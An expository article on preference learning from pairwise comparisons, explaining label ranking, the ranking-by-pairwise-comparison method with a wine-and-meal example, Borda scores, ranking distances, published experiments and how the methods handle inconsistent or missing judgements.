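# Preference learning from pairwise comparisons, and how far people's comparisons can be relied on

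## Comparisons, rankings and the three learning tasks

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to rank alternatives from statements of the form "a is preferred to b". The computer scientists Johannes Fürnkranz and Eyke Hüllermeier gave the field its standard formulation in a series of works between 2003 and 2010. Search engines, online shops and the developers of large language models all collect such data. Much of it comes from people, so a learned ranking can depend heavily on how well people compare the alternatives.

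Suppose a person tastes red wines two at a time and names the one she likes better in each pair, without giving marks. A program has her answers and laboratory measurements of every bottle's acidity, chlorides, density and sulphates. It must rank a dozen wines that she has never compared. From here on, "judge" means anyone who makes comparisons, as she does. *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) illustrates the problem using red wines with similar laboratory measurements.

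### Orders and utilities

Each of the judge's answers is a pairwise comparison, a judgement that puts one of two alternatives ahead of the other, written a ≻ b. Such a judgement is ordinal, meaning that it gives only the order. A ≻ B doesn't show whether she found wine A slightly rounder or wine B undrinkable. A numerical judgement, such as 7 out of 10 for A and 4 for B, also implies that a scale exists and that the two wines are three steps apart on it.

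A ranking is a strict total order. It is total, so for any two different wines, either a ≻ b or b ≻ a. It is asymmetric, so both can't hold at once. It is also transitive, so if a ≻ b and b ≻ c, then a ≻ c. Three wines can be ranked in 6 ways, and ten in 3,628,800. A partial order is also asymmetric and transitive, but it leaves some pairs unordered. For example, a judge has a partial order if they can rank the reds and rank the whites but can't compare a red with a white.

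A utility function f gives every wine a number, and a ≻ b holds when f(a) > f(b). Economists usually represent preferences this way, which involves two implicit assumptions. The first is that every pair of wines can be compared, including pairs the judge would decline to order, because given any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. The second is that preferences are transitive, because "larger than" is transitive among numbers. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no utility function can represent those preferences, since it would have to satisfy f(A) > f(B) > f(C) > f(A), and no number is larger than itself.

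Treating "cannot compare" as "equally good" can contradict the judge's other answers. Suppose she prefers the Malbec to a Merlot and cannot compare the Sauvignon Blanc with either of them. If "cannot compare" meant equal utility, the Sauvignon Blanc would have the same utility as both, so the Malbec and the Merlot would have the same utility as each other, even though she prefers the Malbec.

Conversely, any ranking of a finite list can be represented by a utility function, which assigns 1 to the last wine, 2 to the next, and so on up. But 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 100 represent the same ranking equally well. The order doesn't determine the gaps between the numbers, so a method that treats the gaps as meaningful must rely on some further assumption.

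### What the program gets and what it must rank

In *Preference Learning*, the introduction to a 2010 book, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier proposed a common terminology for a field that had used several. They distinguished three tasks by the training data and the required prediction.

The wine case so far is an example of object ranking. The input is a finite set of pairwise comparisons between objects, each typically described by a list of features. The output is a function that ranks any set of objects of the same kind, including new ones. The judge and the occasion stay fixed, and only the wines change. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's example is a search engine that learns to order web pages from the links that users click. Lists of search results are long and few people read past the first ten, so researchers often score an object ranker mainly on the top of its list.

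In label ranking, the items stay the same and the case changes instead. Suppose a restaurant offers the same four wines every night: a Biferno Rosso, a Malbec, a Chardonnay and a Sauvignon Blanc. The program needs only a name (a "label") for each wine, not laboratory figures. Each case is described by features such as the type of meal and the time of day. The input is a set of past cases, each with some of the six possible comparisons between the four wines. The output is a function that ranks all four for any new case. A case can also be a person. A travel company might know how some customers rank a fixed set of holiday apartments, and want to predict a new customer's ranking from age and income.

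Ordinary classification is a special case of label ranking. If we know only that the judge chose the Malbec with her steak, that choice yields three comparisons, which place the Malbec ahead of each of the other three wines but leave those three unordered. The training data may be incomplete in this way, and may even contradict itself. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2003), in *Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking*, nevertheless assume that each case has an underlying total order of the labels. They call this acceptable for many practical applications, "at least for the true preferences", and expect the preferences that people reveal to be messier.

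In instance ranking, the program trains on grades instead of comparisons. Each training wine has a grade from an ordered scale, such as poor, fair or good, and the program must rank new wines so that better grades come before worse ones. The order within a grade doesn't matter. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier give the example of conference submissions that reviewers have marked reject, weak reject, weak accept or accept. With only two grades, the usual measure of success is the share of good–poor pairs in which the ranking places the good wine first.

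Developers typically train reward models, which score the outputs of an AI system, on human comparisons. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained one on grades instead. A language model read what users wrote back to a chatbot and sorted the reactions into ordered levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. This produced about 186,000 graded replies. On one standard benchmark, the larger *WildReward* model scored 86.0%, below most of the models trained on pairs, the best of which reached 95.1%. On the hard part of another, which tests resistance to superficial cues such as length, it scored 69.7%, while the best of the others scored 62.8%. Grades can therefore also be workable training data for a reward model.

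The tasks can also be combined. If the program has features for both the wines and the meals, it can learn to score each combination of wine and meal, which Hüllermeier and Słowiński call dyad ranking. A reward model for a language model works this way, because it scores a response together with its prompt.

### Learning a utility function or a preference relation

For object and label ranking alike, there is a choice about what the program should learn from the comparisons.

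The program can learn a utility function f, which gives each alternative a score. Each comparison a ≻ b then becomes a constraint, f(a) > f(b), and the program fits f to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Gerald Tesauro first formalized this idea for object ranking in 1989, using a neural network made of two identical halves, one for each alternative. After training, either half can score an alternative on its own. The arithmetic is especially simple when f is a weighted sum of the laboratory figures. Then f(a) > f(b) exactly when the weighted sum of the differences between the two wines' figures is positive, so learning to rank becomes classifying difference vectors as positive or negative. To rank a dozen new wines, the program scores each one and sorts them by score.

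The program can also learn the preference relation itself, as a function that takes two wines and returns either the preferred one or the probability that the judge would prefer the first. Cohen, Schapire and Singer (1999) did this for object ranking in *Learning to Order Things*. Their learned function returns a number between 0 and 1 for each ordered pair, with values near 1 strongly recommending that the first item be ranked ahead. Training doesn't guarantee that these preferences are consistent. The function may favour A over B, B over C and C over A, so the program needs another step to turn pairs into a ranking. Cohen and colleagues proved that finding the ranking that agrees best with such a function is NP-complete, so exact search is impractical for long lists. They also gave a fast greedy method that provably comes close to the best agreement.

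For label ranking, the utility approach already existed in 2002 as constraint classification, which learns one scoring function per label. Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues claimed the remaining combination, label ranking through a learned relation, as their own contribution in the 2008 journal article *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*. Their method, ranking by pairwise comparison, trains one classifier for each pair of labels and then combines their predictions by voting.

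A preference relation can express more than a utility function, because it can include unordered pairs and cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Hüllermeier and Słowiński count this as a possible advantage, but it is lost when a ranking is needed, because a ranking cannot contain cycles.

### Why comparisons and not scores

Hüllermeier and colleagues give two reasons for working with comparisons directly. The first is that it is very hard to keep a scale consistent even when one person gives all the scores, and harder still across several people. The wine judge may give a 7 on Monday to the best bottle of a poor evening and a 7 on Friday to the worst bottle of a good one. Another judge may never go below 5. Cohen and colleagues had already noted that a program that reads film ratings as preferences need not assume that a "7" means the same to every user. If each judge applies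 a personal but steady scale, only the order of the scores carries over from one judge to another, and a comparison records that order. If a judge's scale drifts from day to day, tasting both wines on the same evening removes at least the drift between evenings.

The other reason is that it is typically easier for a program to learn which item is better in each pair separately than to learn a score for all the items at once.

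The argument about scales is a reason to ask people for comparisons, but not a reason to avoid utility functions, since Tesauro's network learned a utility function from comparisons without ever seeing a score. Only the argument about ease of learning favours learning the preference relation itself. Present-day reward models learn a utility function from comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that what it calls the "utility function" is commonly called the reward function in the literature on human feedback.

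The preference for comparisons now appears in textbooks. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives inconsistent reward values as the reason for showing people two outputs at a time, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes comparisons as often easier and more reliable than scores. The 2008 article argues for comparisons without testing experimentally whether people are more consistent when they compare than when they rate.

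Sometimes a comparison is the only information available. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a user who looks at a list of unread emails and opens the third one first. We can reasonably infer that this message should have been ranked above the others, but not that it was urgent or how urgent it was.

Comparing items can take more judgments than scoring them. Ten wines need ten scores but make 45 pairs. If the judge's preferences are transitive, nine comparisons would be enough to fix the whole ranking, each between a wine and the next one down, but only someone who already knew the ranking could choose them.

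### How far apart two rankings are

We can measure how good a predicted ranking is by its distance from the judge's own ranking, and two distances are standard. The Kendall distance is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in opposite order. The Spearman distance is the sum of the squared differences between each alternative's positions in the two rankings. If the judge's ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C, the six possible predictions have the following distances from it.

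| Predicted ranking | Kendall distance | Spearman distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A ≻ B ≻ C | 0 | 0 |
| B ≻ A ≻ C | 1 | 2 |
| A ≻ C ≻ B | 1 | 2 |
| B ≻ C ≻ A | 2 | 6 |
| C ≻ A ≻ B | 2 | 6 |
| C ≻ B ≻ A | 3 | 8 |

Compared with A ≻ B ≻ C, the ranking C ≻ A ≻ B reverses two pairs, A–C and B–C. A and B each move down one place and C moves up two, so the squared differences in position add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

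The two distances put predictions in the same order when there are three wines, but can order them differently when there are four. Against A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, the predictions B ≻ A ≻ D ≻ C and C ≻ A ≻ B ≻ D both reverse two pairs, but their Spearman distances are 4 and 6, because squaring penalises one wine that is far out of place more than several that are slightly out. The choice of distance affects which method of combining comparisons is best. Neither distance depends on where in the list a mistake falls. Against A ≻ B ≻ C, the predictions B ≻ A ≻ C and A ≻ C ≻ B score the same, although only the first would lead the judge to buy the wrong bottle.

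Researchers often rescale both distances to run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. If D is the corresponding distance and m is the number of alternatives, Kendall's coefficient is 1 − 4D/(m(m − 1)) and Spearman's is 1 − 6D/(m(m² − 1)). The prediction C ≻ A ≻ B has a Kendall coefficient of about −0.33 and a Spearman coefficient of −0.5.

### From 2003 to reward models

The 2003 paper posed the label-ranking problem and solved it by training one classifier for each pair of labels and counting their votes. The 2008 article added the theory, including a proof of which distance between rankings the vote minimises, and tested the method against rivals. The 2010 book described how the method relates to similar ones and settled the names of the three learning tasks.

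Preference data come from several sources. Clicking on one search result and not on those near it counts as a comparison, though a biased one, and so does choosing one product over another. The largest recent use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a reward model learned from people's judgements guides the training of another model. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the method to two 2011 papers that independently proposed replacing numerical rewards with qualitative feedback such as pairwise preferences. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues, including Hüllermeier (2026), apply label-ranking ideas to reward models and ask whether the probabilities these models assign to comparisons match how often each answer occurs.

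The framework covers more than people's preferences. Hüllermeier and colleagues state in a footnote that they mean "preference" in a wide sense, as a kind of order relation, so a ≻ b can mean that algorithm a outperforms algorithm b on some problem, that one event is more probable than another, or that one student graduates before another. Their experiments also used such orderings. In 2003 they took rankings from a simulated agent that ordered its actions by expected utility, because they knew of no large real data set that was suitable. In 2008 half of the ten data sets ranked the moments at which yeast genes were most active, and the other half ranked classes by the probabilities that a simple classifier gave them. One of the classifier-based sets, "wine", has 178 examples and three classes, and its rankings reflect those probabilities rather than anyone's taste in wine.

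## Ranking by pairwise comparison, step by step

Ranking by pairwise comparison (RPC) trains a separate classifier for every pair of labels. To rank the labels for a new case, it runs all the classifiers, adds up the results for each label and sorts the labels by their totals. With m labels there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so three wines need three classifiers and ten need 45.

### A worked example

Hüllermeier and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented data set of three labels and three yes-or-no features. The table below shows the same data, with wines as the labels and meals as the cases. The judge has compared one or two pairs of wines at each of seven meals.

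| Meal | Evening | Red meat | Cream sauce | The judge's answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | Malbec ≻ Chardonnay, Chardonnay ≻ Sauvignon |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | Malbec ≻ Chardonnay, Sauvignon ≻ Chardonnay |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | Chardonnay ≻ Malbec |
| 4 | yes | no | no | Chardonnay ≻ Malbec, Malbec ≻ Sauvignon |
| 5 | no | no | no | Sauvignon ≻ Malbec |
| 6 | no | yes | no | Sauvignon ≻ Chardonnay, Sauvignon ≻ Malbec |
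| 7 | no | yes | yes | Malbec ≻ Sauvignon |

The program first sorts these eleven answers into one data set per pair. Meals 1 to 4 go into the Malbec–Chardonnay set, meals 1, 2 and 6 into the Chardonnay–Sauvignon set, and meals 4 to 7 into the Malbec–Sauvignon set. The program uses only direct comparisons. The judge's answers at meal 1 imply that she prefers the Malbec to the Sauvignon, but she didn't compare those two wines at that meal, so it stays out of the Malbec–Sauvignon set.

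Every meal in a set now has one of two answers, so any method that learns yes-or-no classifications will do. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier used decision trees in 2003, and the 2008 article used logistic regression. For these seven meals, three simple rules fit all the answers:

- Malbec ≻ Chardonnay if there is red meat, and otherwise the reverse.
- Chardonnay ≻ Sauvignon if there is a cream sauce, and otherwise the reverse.
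- Malbec ≻ Sauvignon if it is evening or there is a cream sauce, and otherwise the reverse.

Now the judge orders a lunch with a cream sauce and no red meat. The rules give Chardonnay ≻ Malbec, Chardonnay ≻ Sauvignon and Malbec ≻ Sauvignon. Counting each as a vote, the Chardonnay gets two, the Malbec one and the Sauvignon none, so the predicted ranking is Chardonnay ≻ Malbec ≻ Sauvignon. (The article's diagram puts the label that stands for the Malbec first in this case, which contradicts the first rule.)

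The votes can also tie. For an evening meal with neither red meat nor cream sauce, the same rules give Chardonnay ≻ Malbec, Malbec ≻ Sauvignon and Sauvignon ≻ Chardonnay, a cycle in which each wine gets one vote. This happens even though meal 4 had exactly these features and the judge's two answers there were consistent. The Chardonnay–Sauvignon classifier had no answer from meal 4 to learn from, and the program trains each classifier separately. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier broke such ties in favour of the label that most often came first in the training data, and broke any remaining ties at random.

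Ties are much rarer if each classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1 as an estimate of the preference probability p(a≻b), the probability that the judge prefers a to b. One classifier per pair is still enough, because p(b≻a) = 1 − p(a≻b). A label's total is then its Borda score, the sum of its preference probabilities against all the other labels. Suppose that for the evening meal the classifiers output 0.9 for Chardonnay ≻ Malbec, 0.8 for Malbec ≻ Sauvignon and only 0.6 for Sauvignon ≻ Chardonnay. The Borda scores are:

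- Chardonnay: 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3
- Malbec: 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9
- Sauvignon: 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8

The predicted ranking is Chardonnay ≻ Malbec ≻ Sauvignon, because the two confident classifiers outweighed the unsure one. This ranking agrees with both of the judge's answers at meal 4.

### Why the program adds up the probabilities

Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz's *Ranking by Pairwise Comparison* proves that adding up the outputs is the best possible choice under certain conditions, and the 2008 article includes the same proof.

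The proof allows the same case to have different rankings on different occasions, because a few features rarely determine what someone wants. Two people of the same age and sex may rank a set of products differently, and the wine judge may rank the wines differently at two meals that look identical in the data. Each case therefore has a probability distribution over all possible rankings.

If every classifier outputs the true preference probability, sorting the labels by Borda score provably minimises the expected Spearman distance between the predicted and actual rankings.

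The first step of the proof connects a label's Borda score to its average position. A label's position is 1 plus the number of labels ahead of it. Its expected position is therefore 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each other label beats it. Since there are m − 1 other labels, and each beats it with probability 1 minus its own chance of winning, this comes to

expected position = m − Borda score.

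For example, a wine that beats each of two rivals with probability 0.6 has a Borda score of 1.2 and an expected position of 3 − 1.2 = 1.8. Sorting by Borda score from highest to lowest gives the same order as sorting by expected position from first to last.

The Spearman distance adds up squared errors in position. If the program predicts position q for a label, the expected squared error is the variance of the label's actual position plus (q − expected position)². The variance doesn't depend on the prediction, so the program only has to assign the positions 1 to m to minimize the sum of the squared differences from the expected positions. Sorting the labels by expected position does this. If a prediction puts a behind b although a has the earlier expected position, swapping them reduces the sum by twice the product of the gap between their predicted positions and the gap between their expected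 positions. Repeating such swaps leads to the sorted order.

The proof makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution and doesn't require a utility function behind the judge's answers. It does require every classifier to output the true probability, which Hüllermeier and colleagues call "a relatively strong assumption" that might hold only approximately in practice. But the prediction depends only on the order of the Borda scores, so it stays optimal if the classifiers' errors cancel out or are too small to change that order.

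In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies and colleagues tested the calibration of several label-ranking models on two real data sets, one about films and one about politics. If a model is calibrated, a comes ahead of b in 70% of the cases where it predicts a ≻ b with probability 0.7. RPC had the best calibration for pairs, but its calibration became poor when they converted its outputs into a single score per label.

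The theorem requires more than good calibration. Suppose the judge always prefers the Malbec with red meat and never without it, and 60% of her meals include red meat. A classifier that outputs 0.6 for every meal is perfectly calibrated, but its output is wrong for every meal because the true probability is always either 0 or 1.

Even perfect preference probabilities don't fully determine the distribution of rankings. Suppose the judge's ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c half the time and c ≻ b ≻ a the other half. Every preference probability is then 0.5, as it would be if her ranking alternated between a ≻ c ≻ b and b ≻ c ≻ a. The most probable rankings in the two cases are completely different, but the pairwise data are identical, so no method of combining the classifiers can distinguish them. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz conclude that RPC can't in general find the single most probable ranking, even when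 the judge supplies complete rankings for training, because it splits them into pairs before learning.

### A different distance can give a different winner

The theorem is about the Spearman distance. If we measure errors by the Kendall distance, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite order, a different ranking can be best.

Suppose that at a certain kind of meal the judge's ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c with probability 0.6 and b ≻ c ≻ a with probability 0.4. Then p(a≻b) = 0.6, p(a≻c) = 0.6 and p(b≻c) = 1. The Borda scores are 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for a, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for b, and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for c. RPC therefore predicts b ≻ a ≻ c. The six possible predictions have the following expected distances from the judge's ranking.

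| Predicted ranking | Expected Spearman distance | Expected Kendall distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| b ≻ a ≻ c | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| a ≻ b ≻ c | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| b ≻ c ≻ a | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| a ≻ c ≻ b | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| c ≻ b ≻ a | 5.6 | 2.2 |
| c ≻ a ≻ b | 6.0 | 2.0 |

As the theorem implies, b ≻ a ≻ c has the smallest expected Spearman distance, but a ≻ b ≻ c has the smallest expected Kendall distance. The judge puts a either first or last, so predicting that a comes first is usually right but otherwise two places out, and squaring makes a two-place error count four times as much as a one-place error. Wine b is always first or second, so putting it at the top is safer, although the resulting ranking, b ≻ a ≻ c, is a compromise that the judge never holds.

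In this example a is a Condorcet winner, an alternative that beats each of the others with probability above one half. RPC nevertheless places it second, which Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge can happen. Whether this matters depends on how the ranking is used. If the restaurant pours only the top wine on the predicted list, that wine should be a, because it is the judge's favourite 60% of the time and b only 40%.

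RPC can also minimise the expected Kendall distance, and the classifiers don't need retraining. Only the last step changes. Each time a prediction puts one label ahead of another, it adds to the expected distance the probability that the judge has them the other way round. For a ≻ b ≻ c, the sum is p(b≻a) + p(c≻a) + p(c≻b) = 0.4 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.8. (The last line of the derivation in the 2008 article has its indices reversed, with p(a≻b) where p(b≻a) belongs. Taken literally, it would give a ≻ b ≻ c a distance of 2.2, which is the correct figure for the opposite order.)

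Ranking by Borda score takes only addition and sorting. Finding the ranking that minimises the expected Kendall distance is NP-hard in general, like the search for the best agreement that Cohen and colleagues studied, and fifteen labels already have about 1.3 trillion possible rankings. Hüllermeier and colleagues point out that label sets are usually small enough that this is not a serious obstacle. They also cite a proof that the Borda order is never more than five times as far from the judge's ranking, in Kendall distance, as the best order is. In the example above, it is 1.25 times as far.

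### When a classifier is wrong

The choice of the last step also matters when the classifiers make mistakes. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz's *Comparison of Ranking Procedures in Pairwise Preference Learning* gives an example where the true ranking is a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d and five of the six classifiers are right. The sixth outputs only 0.1 for a ≻ d. The Borda scores are 1.8 for a, 1.9 for b, 1.2 for c and 1.1 for d, so the one wrong classifier is enough to move b into first place. The ranking that least contradicts the classifiers' outputs is the correct one, a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. Finding that ranking is the same calculation as minimising the expected Kendall distance.

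They then compared the two approaches in a simulation with five labels. They drew each classifier's output at random from a bell-shaped curve cut off at 0 and 1, and varied how high the curve's peak was and how widely the outputs spread. They ran each of the twenty settings 100,000 times and scored the results from 0 (a perfect prediction) to 1 (a completely reversed one).

When the classifiers were strong, looking for the least contradicted ranking was clearly better. With a peak at 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its average error was 0.0012, against 0.0220 for Borda scores. When the standard deviation rose to 0.5, Borda scores were slightly better, with an average error of 0.5093 against 0.5162. Across the 20 settings, Borda scores had the lower error in 14. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the simulation had one true ranking and random outputs, whereas the theorem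 assumes that the outputs are the true probabilities.

In the same simulation, adding up probabilities did better than counting whole votes in 17 of the 20 settings. Whole votes did better only with strong classifiers, where rounding an output of 0.7 up to 1 usually moves it closer to the truth.

### The rivals and their training cost

In 2008 the main alternatives to RPC were methods that learn utility functions. The closest counterpart is constraint classification, which Har-Peled and colleagues introduced. It scores each label with a weighted sum of the case's features and learns the weights for all labels together, using a single classifier.

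The method turns each comparison into a list of numbers. With three wines and three features, the list has nine entries, three for each wine. Meal 1 has the features (1, 1, 1), and the judge preferred the Malbec to the Chardonnay. The list therefore contains (1, 1, 1) for the Malbec, (−1, −1, −1) for the Chardonnay and (0, 0, 0) for the Sauvignon. The weighted sum of these numbers is positive exactly when the Malbec's score is higher than the Chardonnay's. The method adds this list to the training data as a positive example, and a copy with all the signs reversed as a negative one.

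The log-linear models that Dekel and colleagues proposed also score each label. In the version that Hüllermeier and colleagues tested, the scores are again weighted sums of the features, but training uses boosting, which adjusts the weights over many rounds to reduce the ranking error.

RPC produces many small training sets, while constraint classification produces one large one, which takes much longer to train on if training time grows faster than the number of examples. Suppose training time grows with the square of that number, and there are 1,000 cases with complete rankings of ten labels. RPC trains 45 classifiers on 1,000 examples each, which takes 45 × 1,000² = 45 million units of time. Constraint classification trains one classifier on 90,000 examples, which takes 8.1 billion units, or 180 times as long. Each of its examples also has ten times as many features.

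More generally, let n be the number of cases, d the average number of comparisons per case, and nᵃ the time the underlying learning method needs for n examples. Training time is then at most proportional to d·nᵃ for RPC, and proportional to dᵃ·nᵃ for constraint classification. If a = 1, the two grow at the same rate.

The number of comparisons per case depends on what the judge provides. A complete ranking of m labels gives m(m − 1)/2 comparisons, so the computation RPC needs grows with the square of the number of labels. If she names only her favourite, her answer gives only m − 1 comparisons, and the computation grows in proportion to the number of labels.

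The drawback of RPC is that the program must store and run many classifiers. With ten labels, 24 features and linear classifiers, it stores 45 × 24 = 1,080 weights, while a method with one scoring function per label stores 10 × 24 = 240.

### The 2008 experiments

Hüllermeier and colleagues compared RPC with log-linear models and three versions of constraint classification on ten data sets. To keep the comparison fair, they used only methods that draw linear boundaries between classes. They ran tenfold cross-validation five times, each time splitting the data differently into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

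The three versions of constraint classification used a perceptron (a simple method that corrects its weights after each mistake), logistic regression and a support vector machine. The perceptron version was at least as accurate as the other two on every data set. The table gives its results alongside those of RPC and the log-linear models. Accuracy is measured with Kendall's coefficient, which averages 0 for random guessing.

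| Data set | Labels | RPC | Constraint classification | Log-linear | Training time in seconds, same order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iris | 3 | .885 | .836 | .818 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.8 |
| wine | 3 | .921 | .933 | .942 | 0.06 / 0.02 / 0.6 |
| glass | 6 | .882 | .846 | .817 | 0.1 / 0.6 / 1.5 |
| vowel | 11 | .647 | .623 | .601 | 0.9 / 12.5 / 36.1 |
| vehicle | 4 | .854 | .855 | .770 | 0.4 / 1.8 / 2.2 |
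| spo (yeast) | 11 | .140 | .138 | .132 | 11.0 / 343.5 / 61.8 |
| heat (yeast) | 6 | .125 | .126 | .125 | 3.1 / 61.2 / 16.6 |
| dtt (yeast) | 4 | .174 | .180 | .167 | 1.2 / 19.6 / 2.5 |
| cold (yeast) | 4 | .221 | .220 | .209 | 1.2 / 20.9 / 3.0 |
| diau (yeast) | 7 | .332 | .330 | .321 | 4.3 / 84.0 / 27.4 |

RPC had the highest accuracy on six of the ten data sets, with its clearest advantages on iris, glass and vowel. On the yeast data, its accuracy was always within 0.006 of constraint classification's, a gap much smaller than the variation between test rounds. Hüllermeier and colleagues claim only that RPC is "at least competitive" in accuracy, which fits these figures. Kendall's coefficient was also a demanding measure for RPC, because Borda scores are meant to minimise the Spearman distance, while the rivals' training is closer to minimising the Kendall distance.

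A coefficient is easier to interpret when converted to the share of pairs ordered correctly, which is (1 + coefficient)/2. RPC ordered about 94% of pairs correctly on iris, but only 67% on the best yeast set and 56% on the worst, where guessing would give 50%. All the methods did about equally badly on the yeast sets, probably because the 24 features of each gene contain little information about when the gene is most active.

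The difference in training time was much larger. RPC trained fastest of the three on every data set except wine. On spo, it took 11 seconds, while the perceptron version of constraint classification took almost six minutes and the support vector machine version took more than seven days. RPC was slower at making predictions, but even on spo a test round took less than a tenth of a second.

### Missing comparisons

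Judges seldom rank everything, so it matters how well the method works with incomplete rankings. Hüllermeier and colleagues tested this by removing labels from the training rankings at random. This removes a larger share of the comparisons than of the labels, because each comparison needs both of its labels. If half of the labels are missing, only a quarter of the comparisons remain.

All the methods performed well, but RPC lost slightly more accuracy than constraint classification, and the log-linear models lost the least. Hüllermeier and colleagues suggest that training so many classifiers makes RPC more flexible, which helps when there is plenty of data but hurts when there is little. They also found that, for the same total number of comparisons, many cases with a few comparisons each were about as useful as fewer cases with complete rankings.

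The 2003 experiments with a simulated agent show that it also matters which comparisons are missing. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier trained RPC on 1,000 cases with ten possible actions each, using three different selections from the 45 possible comparisons per case.

| Comparisons in the training data | Wrong about the best action | Spearman's coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 45 | 15.8% | .940 |
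| Only the 9 that involve the best action | 16.7% | .711 |
| Only the 36 that don't involve it | 24.3% | .937 |

Asking a judge only for their favourite works almost as well as asking for a full ranking if the aim is to predict the favourite, but much worse if the aim is to predict the whole ranking. When comparisons were instead removed at random, about half could be removed before the predictions became much worse.

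*An extension of "MORE–PLR"* (Thies, Alfaro and Bengs, 2026) compares RPC with nine variants of a simpler method that predicts each label's position directly as a number. All ten methods used random forests, which average many decision trees. RPC came last on average on 13 data sets with complete rankings and no ties, but first on 18 data sets in which labels could tie.

The version of RPC in this benchmark differed from the one described above. Its classifiers could also predict a tie, and its last step looked for the closest ranking with ties instead of sorting by Borda scores. It could therefore predict ties even where the data had none, which may explain part of its poor result on complete rankings. But the other methods could also predict ties, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

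The benchmark also suggests why missing labels are a particular problem for RPC. Suppose the judge ranks three of the four wines and leaves out the Chardonnay. A method that trains one model per wine loses that meal only for the Chardonnay model. RPC loses it for three of its six classifiers, the ones that involve the Chardonnay. On the data with ties, RPC was still first with 30% of the labels missing, but fell to third with 60% missing. The differences among the top three were not statistically significant.

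The last step can make up for some of this. In *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking problem*, Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025) kept the learning method the same and compared the standard way of turning preference probabilities into a ranking with ties against Borda scores, treating labels with nearly equal scores as tied. On complete data, the standard method did slightly better. With 30% of the labels missing, Borda scores did better, and with 60% missing their lead was larger, although none of these differences was statistically significant. Borda scores also took about half as long to compute on many of the data sets. *Predicting Rankings of Software Verification Competitions* (2017), which used RPC to rank programs that check other software for errors, likewise describes adding up the preferences as "relatively robust in practice".

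## What the framework assumes about the judge

RPC produces a ranking, but it doesn't need a judge whose answers already fit one. In 2003 Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier wrote that they "do not require the data to be consistent", and in 2008 Hüllermeier and colleagues wrote that "we even allow for inconsistencies". In the introduction to their 2010 book, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier describe a preference as a relaxed constraint, which a solution can violate to some degree if necessary. They do assume that the judge's true preferences, which lie behind the answers, are ordered, but their papers describe those preferences in different ways.

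### What lies behind the answers

The 2003 paper assumes a single true ranking, so every meal has a correct order of the wines, whether or not the judge reports it. Her answers at a single meal may form a cycle. The formal definition rules out only preferring a wine to itself and answering both a ≻ b and b ≻ a at the same meal. She can still answer a ≻ b at one meal and b ≻ a at the next, even if the two meals have identical features.

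The 2008 article assumes a probability distribution over rankings, which changes what counts as a mistake. Suppose the judge picks the Malbec over the Chardonnay with steak 70% of the time. Under the 2003 assumption, she always prefers the Malbec and gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Under the 2008 assumption, she may want the Chardonnay on 30% of occasions, in which case all her answers are right. A good classifier outputs 0.7 either way, and we can't tell from her answers about this one pair which description is true. The article also allows for real mistakes, since it accepts comparisons that conflict "due to observation errors".

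The two descriptions do differ when she compares three wines at one meal. If all three answers come from the same ranking, they can't form a cycle, even if her ranking changes from meal to meal. If she has a fixed ranking and gets each answer right independently with probability q, a cycle has probability q(1 − q). For the true ranking a ≻ b ≻ c, she produces one either by getting only a–c wrong (probability q²(1 − q)) or by getting only a–c right (probability q(1 − q)²). At q = 0.9, 9% of triples form cycles, and at q = 0.6, 24% do, almost as many as the 25% that coin flips would produce.

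In *Comparison of Ranking Procedures in Pairwise Preference Learning*, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz reverse the 2003 description. They treat the true preferences as matters of degree, and the ranking as what a person reveals when forced to make a definite choice. Someone who makes such choices "in a consistent (rational) way" should end up with a ranking of all the alternatives. This is the closest these papers come to requiring consistent choices, but it describes the ranking that the program should predict, not the quality of the training data.

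The 2003 description has lasted longest. Hüllermeier and Słowiński still used it two decades later, describing label ranking as having a true target ranking behind the training data.

### The coin-flip experiment

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier tested how much inconsistency RPC can tolerate, using the same simulated agent as in their experiments on missing comparisons. The agent must choose between several actions without knowing which of ten possible states the world is in. Each action has a random utility between 0 and 1 in each state. A case is a list of ten probabilities, one for each state, and the agent ranks its actions by expected utility.

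In a version with two states, walking to work has utility 0.9 in sunshine and 0.2 in rain, while the bus has 0.5 and 0.6. If the chance of rain is 30%, walking has an expected utility of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69 and the bus has 0.53, so the agent prefers walking. If the chance of rain is 60%, the figures are 0.48 and 0.56, so it prefers the bus. The agent's true preferences are orderly, in that ties have probability zero and a weighted sum of the state probabilities determines which of any two actions is better.

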